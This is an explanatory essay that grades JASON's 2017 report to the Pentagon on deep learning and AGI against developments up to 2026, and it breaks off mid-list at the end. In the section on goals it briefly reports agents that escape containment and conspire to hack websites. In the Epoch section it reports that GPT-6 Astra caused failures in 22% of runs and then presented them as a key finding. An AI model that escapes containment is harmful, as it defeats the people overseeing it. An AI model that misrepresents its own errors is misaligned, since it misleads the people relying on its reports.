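# JASON's 2017 report to the Pentagon on deep learning and artificial general intelligence, graded against what followed

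## What JASON was asked and what it answered

In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists that studies technical questions for the US government, published *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, an unclassified study of artificial intelligence (AI) for the US Department of Defense (DoD). JASON called deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, a revolution of great value to the military, but judged it weak on reliability. It also saw no sign of a matching advance toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can perform any task a human might do. Readers can now check these judgments against almost ten years of later events, including the rise of large language models, the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots.

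JASON dates from 1959, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in military technology. The name comes from the leader of the Argonauts in Greek myth and is not an acronym. Members spend their summers on questions that federal agencies pay them to answer, and most stay anonymous. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, reported in *JASON and the Bureaucrats* that JASON had about 40 members in 2019, produced 12 to 15 reports a year and cost taxpayers about $7 million annually. The members choose new members themselves. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, writing in the federation's *JASON Abides*, credited this rule with keeping political allies off the panel, but added that independence "does not guarantee that they will be right or effective". The Pentagon ended its standing contract with JASON in 2019, as Aftergood reported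 in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019), but other parts of the government kept the group going, and it was still delivering studies in March 2026, including *Plutonium Aging* (2026).

The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, then Stephen Welby, paid for the AI study. His office wanted JASON to explain, to technically minded readers without any training in computer science, what lay behind the recent advances, how they might or might not relate to AGI, and what the Pentagon should do to support basic research. Basic research, or "6.1" in the Pentagon's budget language, is unclassified work that isn't aimed at a specific product.

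Seventeen people briefed JASON on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. Nine were university academics, six came from the Pentagon and its research agencies, one came from the National Science Foundation, and one, Peter Norvig, came from Google. No briefing was classified, and none covered the Pentagon's own development programmes, so JASON could not judge what the armed forces were already building. JASON found that cutting-edge research increasingly required organisations with large data sets and many chips, but Norvig was the only person from industry who briefed it. It had to rely on what companies had published to learn about most of their work.

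### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, or neurons, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Each neuron takes in several numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by its weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

It then applies a simple non-linear function to z, most often max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result goes to the next layer. In a network that identifies the subject of a photograph, the first layer holds the brightness of each pixel, and the last has one neuron for each possible answer, such as "panda" or "gibbon".

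Without the non-linear step, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum. The early networks of the 1950s and 1960s, called perceptrons, had this defect. They could separate two groups of cases only by a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, so they could not learn even a rule as simple as "one or the other, but not both".

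Training is the process that sets the weights. In its standard form it needs labelled data: examples that people have paired with the right answer, such as a photo tagged "panda". The weights start as random numbers. The training program feeds in an example, compares the network's output a with the right answer y, and computes an error, in the simplest case E = ½(y − a)². It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

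Δw = −η ∂E/∂w

The learning rate, η, controls the size of the step. A single neuron with one input, x = 2, a weight of 0.5 and no bias has an output of 1. If the right answer is 3, the error is 2, and the slope of the error with respect to the weight is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. With η = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.4, to 0.9. The output rises to 1.8, and the error falls to 0.72.

In a deep network, a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it. Back-propagation, whose modern form dates from a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, therefore computes the slopes for the last layer first, uses those to compute the slopes for the layer before, and so on back to the first layer. The program works through the examples in small batches and usually goes through the whole collection dozens of times. Engineers then test the network on examples they kept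 out of training. Only success on those shows that it has learned something more general than the answers to the training examples.

Hardly any of this was new in 2016. JASON traced the basic ideas to the 1980s and earlier, and attributed the delay of more than twenty years to a lack of labelled examples and computing power. A large network trained on few examples fits their quirks and does badly on anything new. Collections like ImageNet, with 1.2 million labelled photographs, helped overcome that problem. Training also consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed to handle images for displays, do many of those multiplications at the same time. By JASON's figures, a single GPU in 2016 could train a standard network on 2,938 images a second, against 100 for a conventional 18-core processor. In 2012 AlexNet, a network with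 about 60 million weights trained on ImageNet photographs using GPUs, won that year's ImageNet competition. Neural networks then spread quickly through image processing and into speech and translation.

### The Pentagon's premise and its four questions

The Pentagon had asked mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), not deep learning. The statement of work, which set JASON's task, began with the complaint that intelligent robots did reasonably well in narrow, well-specified settings but coped poorly with the open, uncertain ones that matter most to the armed forces. Welby's office concluded that to get robust and versatile agents, "we must develop the science base" for AGI. David Han, the official who arranged the briefings, titled his own talk "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence".

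Four numbered questions followed, and JASON answered them in an appendix.

1. Had the breakthroughs arrived that would let engineers build general intelligence for acquiring knowledge, including learning algorithms and ways to organise knowledge for inference? "Generally speaking, no," JASON replied. Progress had been enormous, but AI "continues to advance in a domain specific manner".
2. Had the field made enough progress to create elements of general intelligence for reasoning, planning and problem solving in large, uncertain, open domains? JASON answered that deep learning did work in some partly known, open domains, most notably for self-driving vehicles in cities, but that this success owed nothing to elements of general intelligence.
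3. Did scientists understand the neuroscience of social cognition well enough (a) to design systems that users would trust, and (b) to let systems represent their users' goals, plans and perspective? To the first part JASON said only "No." For the second it saw "considerable potential", subject to its warnings about reliability.
4. Could people trust such agents to perform correctly, and could engineers verify and validate them, with enough security and control built in? The Pentagon was picking up worries from an open letter on AI that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, among others, had signed in 2015. JASON called verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need) "at present, immature", and urged the Pentagon to help turn AI into a true engineering discipline.

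The second answer weakened the Pentagon's premise the most. The Pentagon had reasoned that machines fail in open settings because they lack general intelligence, so making them robust would first require working out the science of AGI. JASON cited the driverless car as a machine that copes with an open setting without general intelligence. The example depended on how well the cars of 2016 could drive, but if it held, the Pentagon could get much of what it wanted without AGI. JASON also said that none of the elements of the "Third Offset", the Pentagon's plan to keep a technological edge over rival powers, depended on future advances in AGI.

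JASON agreed that AI systems were unreliable in ways the military could not easily tolerate, but it gave a different diagnosis. It attributed the problem to the networks themselves, whose millions of weights nobody could usefully inspect, and to immature engineering practice. On that view, money for engineering might make the systems less brittle, but money for AGI would not. So although the Pentagon had asked how to build up the science of general intelligence, the study's two longest chapters dealt with deep learning and the hardware for it.

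JASON made 11 findings and 6 recommendations. It found that AI would be integral to most future defence systems, but that AGI was at most a small part of AI's relevance to the Pentagon and was further from use than AI that assists people. Neural networks had passed typical human performance on several tasks, but they relied on large labelled data sets and GPUs, needed periodic retraining and were immature in reliability and related qualities. JASON saw promise in systems that combined neural networks with other methods, and in some rival statistical methods. It advised the Pentagon to track and fund the fastest-moving areas, support a discipline of AI engineering, keep its AGI research modest, save and label its own data, give researchers shared data and computing, and look for uses of AI in small embedded devices.

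### Reception

The press treated the study as being more about killer robots than research budgets. Aftergood broke the news on 11 January in Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017). His article, which FAS also carried on its website, relied mostly on JASON's own text, but he added that sentient machines were "still somewhere far over the horizon" and might always remain fiction. JASON had not discussed sentience or estimated how far away AGI was.

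On 19 January, Motherboard covered the study under the headline *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, a stronger claim than anything in the study itself. JASON had written that claims of an existential threat seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, and had quoted a panel of AI researchers who saw no imminent danger, but neither statement ruled out a future threat.

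Aftergood told Motherboard that JASON's reports are "purely advisory" and do not set policy, though officials value them as a "reality check" on what is possible. The Pentagon's spokesperson said that it considers all of JASON's recommendations when deciding on research investments. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to humanity's future, agreed with JASON that existential threats were unlikely in the near term. He thought autonomous weapons were the urgent matter and wanted an international treaty to prevent an arms race in them.

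Andrew Owen Martin, an analyst at the Tungsten Network and secretary of a British society for AI research, took a much harder line than JASON. He said AGI was "not even possible" and compared the hope of building it to digging a tunnel to the moon. He argued that anything interesting in human experience is too poorly defined for either of the two main methods of AI to describe, so there was no reason to expect those methods to achieve what human learning can. This inference is doubtful, because a network that learns from examples does not need a definition of what it learns. Networks can recognise pandas, for example, without anyone having defined "panda". Even if the argument worked, it would apply only to those two methods, and a third might still succeed. JASON did not need such an argument, since it spoke only about the state of the field.

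### Grading a hedged judgment

JASON's report is hard to grade because it gave no date or probability for AGI. It said that AGI was "not currently" advancing rapidly and that there were "no present signs" of a revolution in it. Read literally, these statements describe only 2016, so later events can't refute them. But JASON was advising an office that funds research years before it produces results, and "not currently" is useful to that office only if it also means that rapid progress was probably not coming very soon.

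A statement of this sort can be judged both as a description and as guidance. It is accurate as a description if the systems and papers of 2016 support it and a well-informed panel could not have found the advance in question already under way. It holds up as guidance if the situation lasted for most of the next decade rather than changing within a few years. "No present signs" could also be wrong because JASON saw a sign and did not recognise it. If deep learning itself turned out to lead to more general machines, the sign was the revolution that JASON was describing. That would count against the group even if full AGI did not exist. JASON said no because progress stayed inside separate domains, so a single system that handled many unrelated tasks, without separate training for each, would be enough evidence.

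A few statements can be tested directly. JASON printed a picture with an accordion player in it and remarked that no machine of the day could discuss whether another person in the scene would put money in the player's tip bag, so later machines can be tested on the same task. The panel that saw no imminent threat was writing about the years up to 2030, so its forecast period has not ended. Advice cannot be true or false, so it should be judged by whether the Pentagon would have done well to follow it, given what happened next.

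A judgment is right if the evidence available in December 2026 supports its main point as JASON worded it. It is partly right if one part held and another failed, or if it described 2016 correctly but was a poor guide to what followed. It is wrong if facts from 2016 or later contradict its main point. It is undecided if the evidence is too limited or too mixed to settle it, or if the period it covers has not ended.

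## Why JASON saw no sign of general intelligence

### Three wordings of AGI

JASON described AGI in three different ways within four pages. It first said that AGI research seeks machines that can "successfully perform any task that a human might do". Two pages later, it gave the goal as to "perform any intellectual task that a human being can", a phrase it took from Wikipedia. On the next page, in a passage on military robots, it described AGI as "the ability to set independent goals or intent".

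Doing any task, doing any intellectual task and setting one's own goals are very different tests. "Any task" includes physical work such as mending a boiler or nursing a patient, which "any intellectual task" excludes. Setting goals concerns who decides what a machine does, not how much it can do. A program could do every office job in the country on instruction without ever choosing a goal, while a cat has goals of its own even though it can do almost no human jobs.

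JASON used the goal-setting version to make a sensible point about weapons. The Samsung SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry, can ask a person for a password and shoot if the answer is wrong. JASON said that such machines were not even a small step towards AGI, since they only follow rules, and that the phrase "autonomous weapons" might confuse the public about this. But the point doesn't support JASON's view under the other two versions, because a sentry's lack of goals is no evidence about how many tasks a neural network might one day learn.

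### The five premises

JASON did not set out its case about AGI in one place. Put together from the introduction and the appendix, it runs as follows:

1. Progress in AI, though enormous, was specific to particular domains.
2. Computers had won at chess and Go through special-purpose methods.
3. Deep learning "may impact AGI only modestly".
4. No machine had lasting goals of its own, and none was likely to soon.
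5. AGI research was a small field and was not advancing fast.

JASON concluded that the revolution in AI had no counterpart in AGI.

The premise about domains was partly right. It was correct in 2016 but stopped holding less than four years after JASON reported. In 2016, a network that labelled photographs could not translate a sentence, and AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, could not play chess. JASON's report described the nearest exception. DeepMind had applied one learning method to 43 Atari video games, giving it only the pixels on the screen and the instruction to raise the score, and it beat human players at about half of them. The method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each network could play only one. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, a network trained to predict text, could translate, answer questions and do simple sums from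 a few examples in its instructions, with no retraining between tasks, though it did many of these things badly.

JASON described how people name a task, such as winning at chess or Go, that they think requires real intelligence, and then a machine does it some other way. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with modest chess knowledge and a huge amount of fast, blind search. That year a *New York Times* article predicted that a computer victory over a Go champion would show AI becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining neural networks with search, and JASON saw no breakthrough in general cognition there either. This history is accurate but doesn't fully support JASON's conclusion. If a special-purpose machine can win at Go, winning doesn't prove general intelligence, but the methods behind the win might still lead to more general machines. In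 December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm and no human games to copy, although it needed separate training for each.

JASON based its premise about goals on the 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project. "No machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent have been developed," its panel of prominent researchers wrote, and they thought such machines unlikely "in the near future". The premise matters only if AGI means setting one's own goals. In 2026 AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions on a computer, can stick to a goal for hours, but a person has usually set it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed the warning signs that sceptical colleagues would have accepted twenty years ago,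 including agents that break out of containment and conspire to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals. Aaronson says such prophecies have come true. It is hard to tell from the agents' behaviour whether they have goals of their own or pursue assigned ones by bad means. The premise is undecided for that reason, and because the panel's forecast period runs to 2030.

The premise that AGI was a small field is partly right, depending on what one counts. JASON filed AGI as a small part of "knowledge representation and reasoning", one of seven sub-fields of AI. Several of its briefers worked on general intelligence in this older sense, including John Laird of the University of Michigan, who spoke about cognitive architectures (programs modelled on the overall organisation of the mind). That academic community was small and slow, and it did not produce the advances that followed. But DeepMind's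 founders had set out in 2010 to build general intelligence, and by the time of the report they had Google's money behind them. JASON counted their work as deep learning and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to raise a score) rather than AGI.

The remaining premise is that deep learning's effect on AGI was "modest". JASON's conclusion depends mostly on this premise, because deep learning might itself have been the sign of general intelligence that JASON did not see. JASON had given a reason to doubt the premise.

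### The tip bag

JASON explained its view using a street scene supplied by Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley. Software in 2016 could pick out the pixels that made up one person, estimate a second person's pose in three dimensions, recognise that a third was playing an accordion, and reconstruct a partly hidden bench. But JASON noted that no machine of the day could say whether the second person was going to drop money into the accordionist's tip bag, or even talk about it.

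To discuss the picture, a machine has to know that someone playing an accordion in the street probably wants tips, that some passers-by give but most don't, and that a person's posture may hint at what they will do next. Almost all of this comes from knowing how people behave rather than from the picture itself.

JASON nevertheless saw no "clear, bright line" between what vision software could already do and what might require AGI. It wrote that a plausible discussion of the tip bag was "by no means impossible" for deep learning, given a data set that captured enough of human activity. Companies later did something close to this by training networks on vast amounts of text and images from the web, mostly without labels. Since 2023 the public has been able to show a chatbot a photograph and talk about what the people in it might do. The chatbot may guess wrong about person B, but so may a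 human, and JASON had asked only for a plausible discussion. JASON was right about both the gap in 2016 and how it might close.

This success weakens JASON's wider argument. If more data could give deep learning an ability that seemed to need general intelligence, deep learning might have a very large effect on AGI.

JASON could defend itself with its second finding, that the boundary between existing AI and AGI keeps being shifted by AI's successes, "and will continue to be." On that view, once a machine can discuss the tip bag, doing so no longer counts as AGI. This was right about how people react to progress. Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics dismiss each new achievement and name another that would really impress them. But it is a bad way to measure progress, because if every success becomes ordinary AI as soon as it happens, no success can ever be a sign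 of AGI.

### General ability in 2026

The range of tasks current models can do would have been hard to believe in 2016. OpenAI offers a single model, GPT-6 Astra, for filling in forms, updating customer records, researching online, analysing scientific data, building websites and fixing software. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task.

Mathematicians use Astra too. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) described the next day. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no practical method can approximate the best answer even slightly better than the standard one does. Another was a way to multiply n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, where earlier methods took about n^2.37. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist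 who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper containing its proof so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She asked Astra what one part of the construction guaranteed, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

In November Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of functions that govern the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the models produced 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Mathematics is only one domain, so these results are better evidence of depth than of breadth. Still, they came from deep learning and took long chains of reasoning that nobody in 2016 could get from a neural network.

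Ordinary office work has proved harder in some ways. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average. It counts a task done to that standard as failed, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding than at work that needed judgment. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

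A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, and again none met the employee standard. Epoch is one unusual employer, but results on freelance work are similar. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare AI agents' work with a paid professional's on projects in architecture, video, audio, data analysis and other fields. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects. That is still low, but the best agent managed only 2.5% when the test came out.

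Forecasters disagree about how far away AGI is. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel between April and May 2026 when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, said 2047.

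These dates are probably too late. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the same institute, acknowledged that both groups had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters had predicted some of the slowest progress. The panel also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that by the end of 2027 a company would prefer AI to its entire staff of human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. That would be an enormous change, but the forecast covers only one occupation.

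### Timing and path

JASON's grade for timing depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means doing any task a human might do, JASON's caution was right and has held up for almost ten years, because no system comes near the full range of human physical work. If only intellectual tasks count, JASON was partly right. No system in 2016 could do more than a few of them, but rapid progress began by 2020, and the remaining gap is now in serious dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, calls that model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because its abilities are so uneven. If AGI means choosing one's own goals, the evidence does not settle the matter. Overall, JASON was partly right on timing. An official who read the report in 2017 would correctly have expected no AGI for some years, but would have been unprepared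 for how general machines had become by 2023.

JASON was wrong about the path to general intelligence. Today's most general machines came from scaling up deep learning and combining it with reinforcement learning, both of which JASON had listed among the fastest-moving parts of AI. No other approach has come close. JASON did hedge its claim with "may", and few people in 2016 could have shown that larger networks would generalise so well. But the possibility was not far-fetched even then, and Honglak Lee of the University of Michigan had given JASON a briefing titled "Deep Learning and General Intelligence".

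### Other forecasts from 2016

Others were more willing than JASON to predict when general AI would arrive. In October 2016 the White House's National Science and Technology Council endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In 2019 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* told lawmakers that experts generally agreed it would take "many decades". The White House forecast could still come true, since two decades from 2016 is 2036, but the confidence behind it now looks misplaced.

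Katja Grace and colleagues used a better method in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In 2016 they wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. They asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

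The answers were sensitive to phrasing. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about automating every occupation, instead of every task, the 50% date was 77 years later, in 2138. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap shows that the researchers did not have firm views on timing, and JASON was wise to give no date. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, the 50% date for every task had moved earlier, to 2047.

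### "At best uninformed"

JASON used its account of AGI to answer Stephen Hawking, who had said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat". JASON wrote that such claims "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, because they came from dire predictions about the small field of AGI. JASON discussed public fears of drones as killer robots separately, though Motherboard took the remark to cover those fears too.

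JASON cited no survey of computer scientists, only the AI100 panel, which had discussed imminent threats but not later ones. Aaronson's memories give JASON some support. He writes that twenty years ago, most of his colleagues saw an AI takeover within their lifetimes as a fantasy for people who knew too much science fiction and too little science.

JASON was wrong to claim that most computer scientists considered fears of an existential threat from AI uninformed. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put a 5% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey also described an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, that a highly capable machine with a slightly wrong objective could do great harm. Seventy per cent of respondents thought this pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and only 11% said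 it was not a real one. Those who replied may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't, and not all machine-learning researchers are computer scientists. But they were the people best placed to know, and most of them did not think the worry uninformed. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave extinction or something as bad at least a 10% chance.

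A newer survey, from May and June 2026, covered harms far short of existential catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. This shows that concern about AI has become ordinary.

Russell had briefed JASON on "Prospects for General Intelligence" on 6 July 2016. He took the existential risk from AI seriously and had signed the 2015 open letter. JASON praised his software that detects underground nuclear tests and expected it to cut the number of missed tests by about 60%, but the report's paragraph on existential threats does not mention him.

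### Keeping AGI research "modest"

JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI portfolio "modest", since the area was not advancing rapidly, and to put significant money into AI that assists people. This was right as advice on spending, and it looks better than the argument behind it. In 2017 a large AGI programme would probably have paid for cognitive architectures and similar work, where JASON did not expect a breakthrough soon. The approach that worked needed computing on a scale that companies were willing to buy but a basic-research office was not. The Congressional Research Service put the Pentagon's entire unclassified spending on AI at just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 and $927 million in fiscal 2020. JASON had also told the Pentagon to fund deep learning, so an official who followed all of its advice would have backed the right technology, though as deep learning rather than as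 AGI.

The report was less useful as a guide to what to watch. An official who thought AGI and deep learning were separate subjects had little reason to ask, as language models improved, what more general machines would mean for the armed forces. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to buy such models. That December, in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to form a steering committee on AI more advanced than anything then in use, including AGI, and to work out policy for adopting and controlling it. The act requires a report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

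## What JASON expected of data, rival methods and computing power

### The "dogma"

JASON doubted that deep learning would lead to AGI, and it also had doubts about deep learning as a method. It wrote that the method's successes had given it the status of "a kind of dogma", with four beliefs:

1. Use very deep networks, and make them convolutional "even if you don't know why". A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across a whole picture, so it can spot the same feature in any part of it.
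2. Feed in plain lists of numbers, and let the network find whatever structure the data has.
3. Train on huge amounts of data and build in few assumptions. An engineer designing an autopilot, for example, shouldn't program in the laws of aerodynamics, because with enough data the network can discover them more efficiently.
4. Accept an approximate answer, and don't worry about why it works.

JASON expected "some of the more dogmatic aspects" of this to "gradually lose currency", while neural networks remained as powerful parts of larger systems.

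JASON's belief about data mattered most, and it has gained support since 2017, mainly because researchers found a way around the shortage of labelled data. Epoch AI writes in *AI scaling* that training with more computing, power and data "has consistently led to better performance".

### Training without labels

JASON called the lack of large labelled data sets "perhaps the biggest obstacle" to using deep learning in a particular application, and described several ways to cope. Engineers could combine 5 crops, 2 mirrorings, 5 warps, 5 exposures and 5 colour adjustments to turn one photograph into 1,250. They could train a network on ImageNet, freeze most of its layers and retrain the last few on a small data set. They could also train a network to reproduce its own input, which needs no labels.

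The technique that changed the field appeared in a short passage on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. JASON explained that such a network can learn a language if the trainer feeds it sentences word by word and presents the next word as the right answer. The sentence "The ship left the harbour at dawn" gives these examples:

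| Words so far | Right answer |
|---|---|
| The | ship |
| The ship | left |
| The ship left | the |
| The ship left the | harbour |
| The ship left the harbour | at |
| The ship left the harbour at | dawn |

Seven words of text provide six training examples, one for each word after the first, without any labelling. For each example, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If training raises the probability of "dawn" from 0.05 to 0.5 when "dawn" is the correct word, the error falls from 3.0 to 0.69. Grammar helps with this task, but so do facts, such as that ships leave harbours, and arithmetic, which is the best way to complete "seventeen times three is".

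JASON knew that a network trained this way could then translate sentences or answer questions about them. But it discussed the idea under "Dealing with Small Data Sets" and did not foresee what would happen when companies applied it to much of the text on the web.

Recurrent networks were badly suited to that scale because they have to process words one at a time. In June 2017, five months after the report, researchers at Google published the transformer, a network that compares words directly using a technique called attention. For each word, it scores how relevant the others are, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines information from those words according to the weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. During training, a GPU can do this for every word in a passage at once. JASON had discussed attention too, but only as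 a way to reduce the computing needed to process photographs by ignoring empty sky.

The transformer could be trained on existing hardware. Google's researchers trained their larger translation model in three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 chips, the same number and type as in the fastest machine for which JASON had listed a training speed. OpenAI combined the transformer with next-word prediction in its first GPT model in 2018 and released GPT-3 two years later.

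JASON's finding that neural networks depended "today" on large labelled data sets is partly right, because it was accurate in 2016 but soon became a poor guide, at least for language. Companies still pay people to label data after pre-training, by writing example answers and rating a network's output. The armed forces also have no collection of sonar recordings comparable to the text on the web. JASON's advice to save operational data for research was sound whether or not the data was labelled.

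The forecast about the dogma is also partly right. Convolution lost its central place, and transformers have taken over much of image processing as well as language. But the belief in learning from data, with few built-in assumptions, became the basis of the industry. Scale alone has not been enough. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods. But those improvements are still ways of learning from data, so they do little to support JASON's forecast.

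### Learning from one example

JASON worried that deep learning was overshadowing probabilistic generative models, which are programs in which people write down how a kind of data comes about, including the role of chance. These differ from what "generative AI" usually means now, which is neural networks that produce text or pictures.

Its main example was a 2015 system by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum that learned a handwritten character from a single example. The program draws characters by choosing a number of strokes, their shapes and their positions. Run forwards, it produces random letters from imaginary alphabets. Given a picture, it works backwards to the strokes that probably made it, using Bayes' rule:

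P(strokes | picture) ∝ P(picture | strokes) × P(strokes)

The first term on the right measures how well those strokes would reproduce the picture, and the second measures how common such strokes are in handwriting. To classify a new drawing, the program finds the example whose strokes best account for it. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 1,024 numbers, but a few strokes can describe a letter, so the program can learn a lot from one example. When people and the program each drew nine new versions of a character, JASON found the results "virtually indistinguishable".

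Lake's characters became a standard test for neural networks. In 2019 he and his co-authors reviewed the results and found notable progress in recognising a character from one example, though often on easier versions of the test, and less progress on other tasks, such as drawing new characters. A different way of learning from few examples soon followed with GPT-3, which needed only a handful because it had already learned so much in pre-training. Lake's program also relied on earlier knowledge, but people had to write it in, and while they can do this for pen strokes, nobody knows how to do it for everything people write about.

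### Listening for nuclear tests

JASON's military example, NET-VISA, has lasted better. Stuart Russell and colleagues designed it for the organisation that monitors the nuclear test-ban treaty. An earthquake or explosion sends waves to stations around the world, but each station also picks up noise, so software has to work out which signals came from the same event. NET-VISA contains a model of where events tend to happen, how long their waves take to arrive and how often each station misses an event. It then looks for the set of events that best explains all the recordings. It also takes missing signals into account, since a supposed large event probably did not happen if a nearby station recorded nothing.

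JASON reported a predicted 60% cut in missed "nuclear events" compared with the previous "human labor-intensive system". It was wrong about both the events, which are overwhelmingly earthquakes, and the comparison, which was with an older automatic program, whose lists human analysts then correct.

In the monitoring organisation's own preliminary tests, Le Bras, Kushida and colleagues (2017) found that NET-VISA cut missed events by 40%. The share of analysts' events that the software found rose by 10% with NET-VISA. If the 10% means percentage points, the old program missed about 25% of events and NET-VISA missed about 15%.

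Analysts began using NET-VISA in January 2018 to search for events that the old program had missed. Over the next 1,200 days or so, their bulletin contained 4.6% more events than in the previous 1,200, or about seven more a day. Natural variation could explain some of the increase, but the old program's count did not rise to match. NET-VISA seems to do slightly worse on earthquakes more than 300 kilometres down. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025) reported in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that its events were going into the organisation's standard lists by September 2025. They were also trying to base the program's assumptions on five to ten years of records, to make its results more consistent.

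The prediction about NET-VISA is partly right, since the gain was real but smaller in the organisation's tests. JASON's broader finding that large probabilistic models would remain "innovative and fruitful", especially for defence, is also partly right. These models work well where scientists understand how the data arises and have few examples of what they are looking for. But JASON had placed them beside deep learning among the fastest-moving parts of AI, and they advanced more slowly than deep learning did.

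### AlphaGo and its successors

JASON thought future systems would be hybrids, with a neural network as one part among several. Its best example was AlphaGo. A Go player has roughly 250 legal moves at each turn, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 3.9 billion sequences. AlphaGo used one network, trained on recorded human games, to suggest promising moves. If it suggests five moves each turn, only 625 four-move sequences remain. A second network estimated who was winning, so the program did not have to play every sequence out to the end of the game. Ordinary search software then explored the remaining moves, sometimes to considerable depth.

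JASON compared this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thought, in which one system makes quick guesses and another calculates slowly. It wondered whether solving some kinds of problem in practice requires such a pair.

Language models in 2026 often work in a similar way, in which the network makes a guess and exact software supplies or tests the answer. A model can look up a fact with a search engine, write a program to do a long calculation, or send a proof to a checker and revise any step that fails.

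The finding that hybrids "show great promise" is therefore right, but JASON expected deep learning to become a building block in more complicated systems, and in practice it became the part that controls them. JASON described AlphaGo's network as "something like a subroutine" because the search, which engineers had written, called the network. A modern language model determines when to call the search engine or the checker, so those are now the subroutines. Models also do some of the slow thinking themselves, by generating long chains of reasoning before they answer.

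### The five sidelined fields

JASON also listed five areas of AI that were "not poised to leap forward at present":

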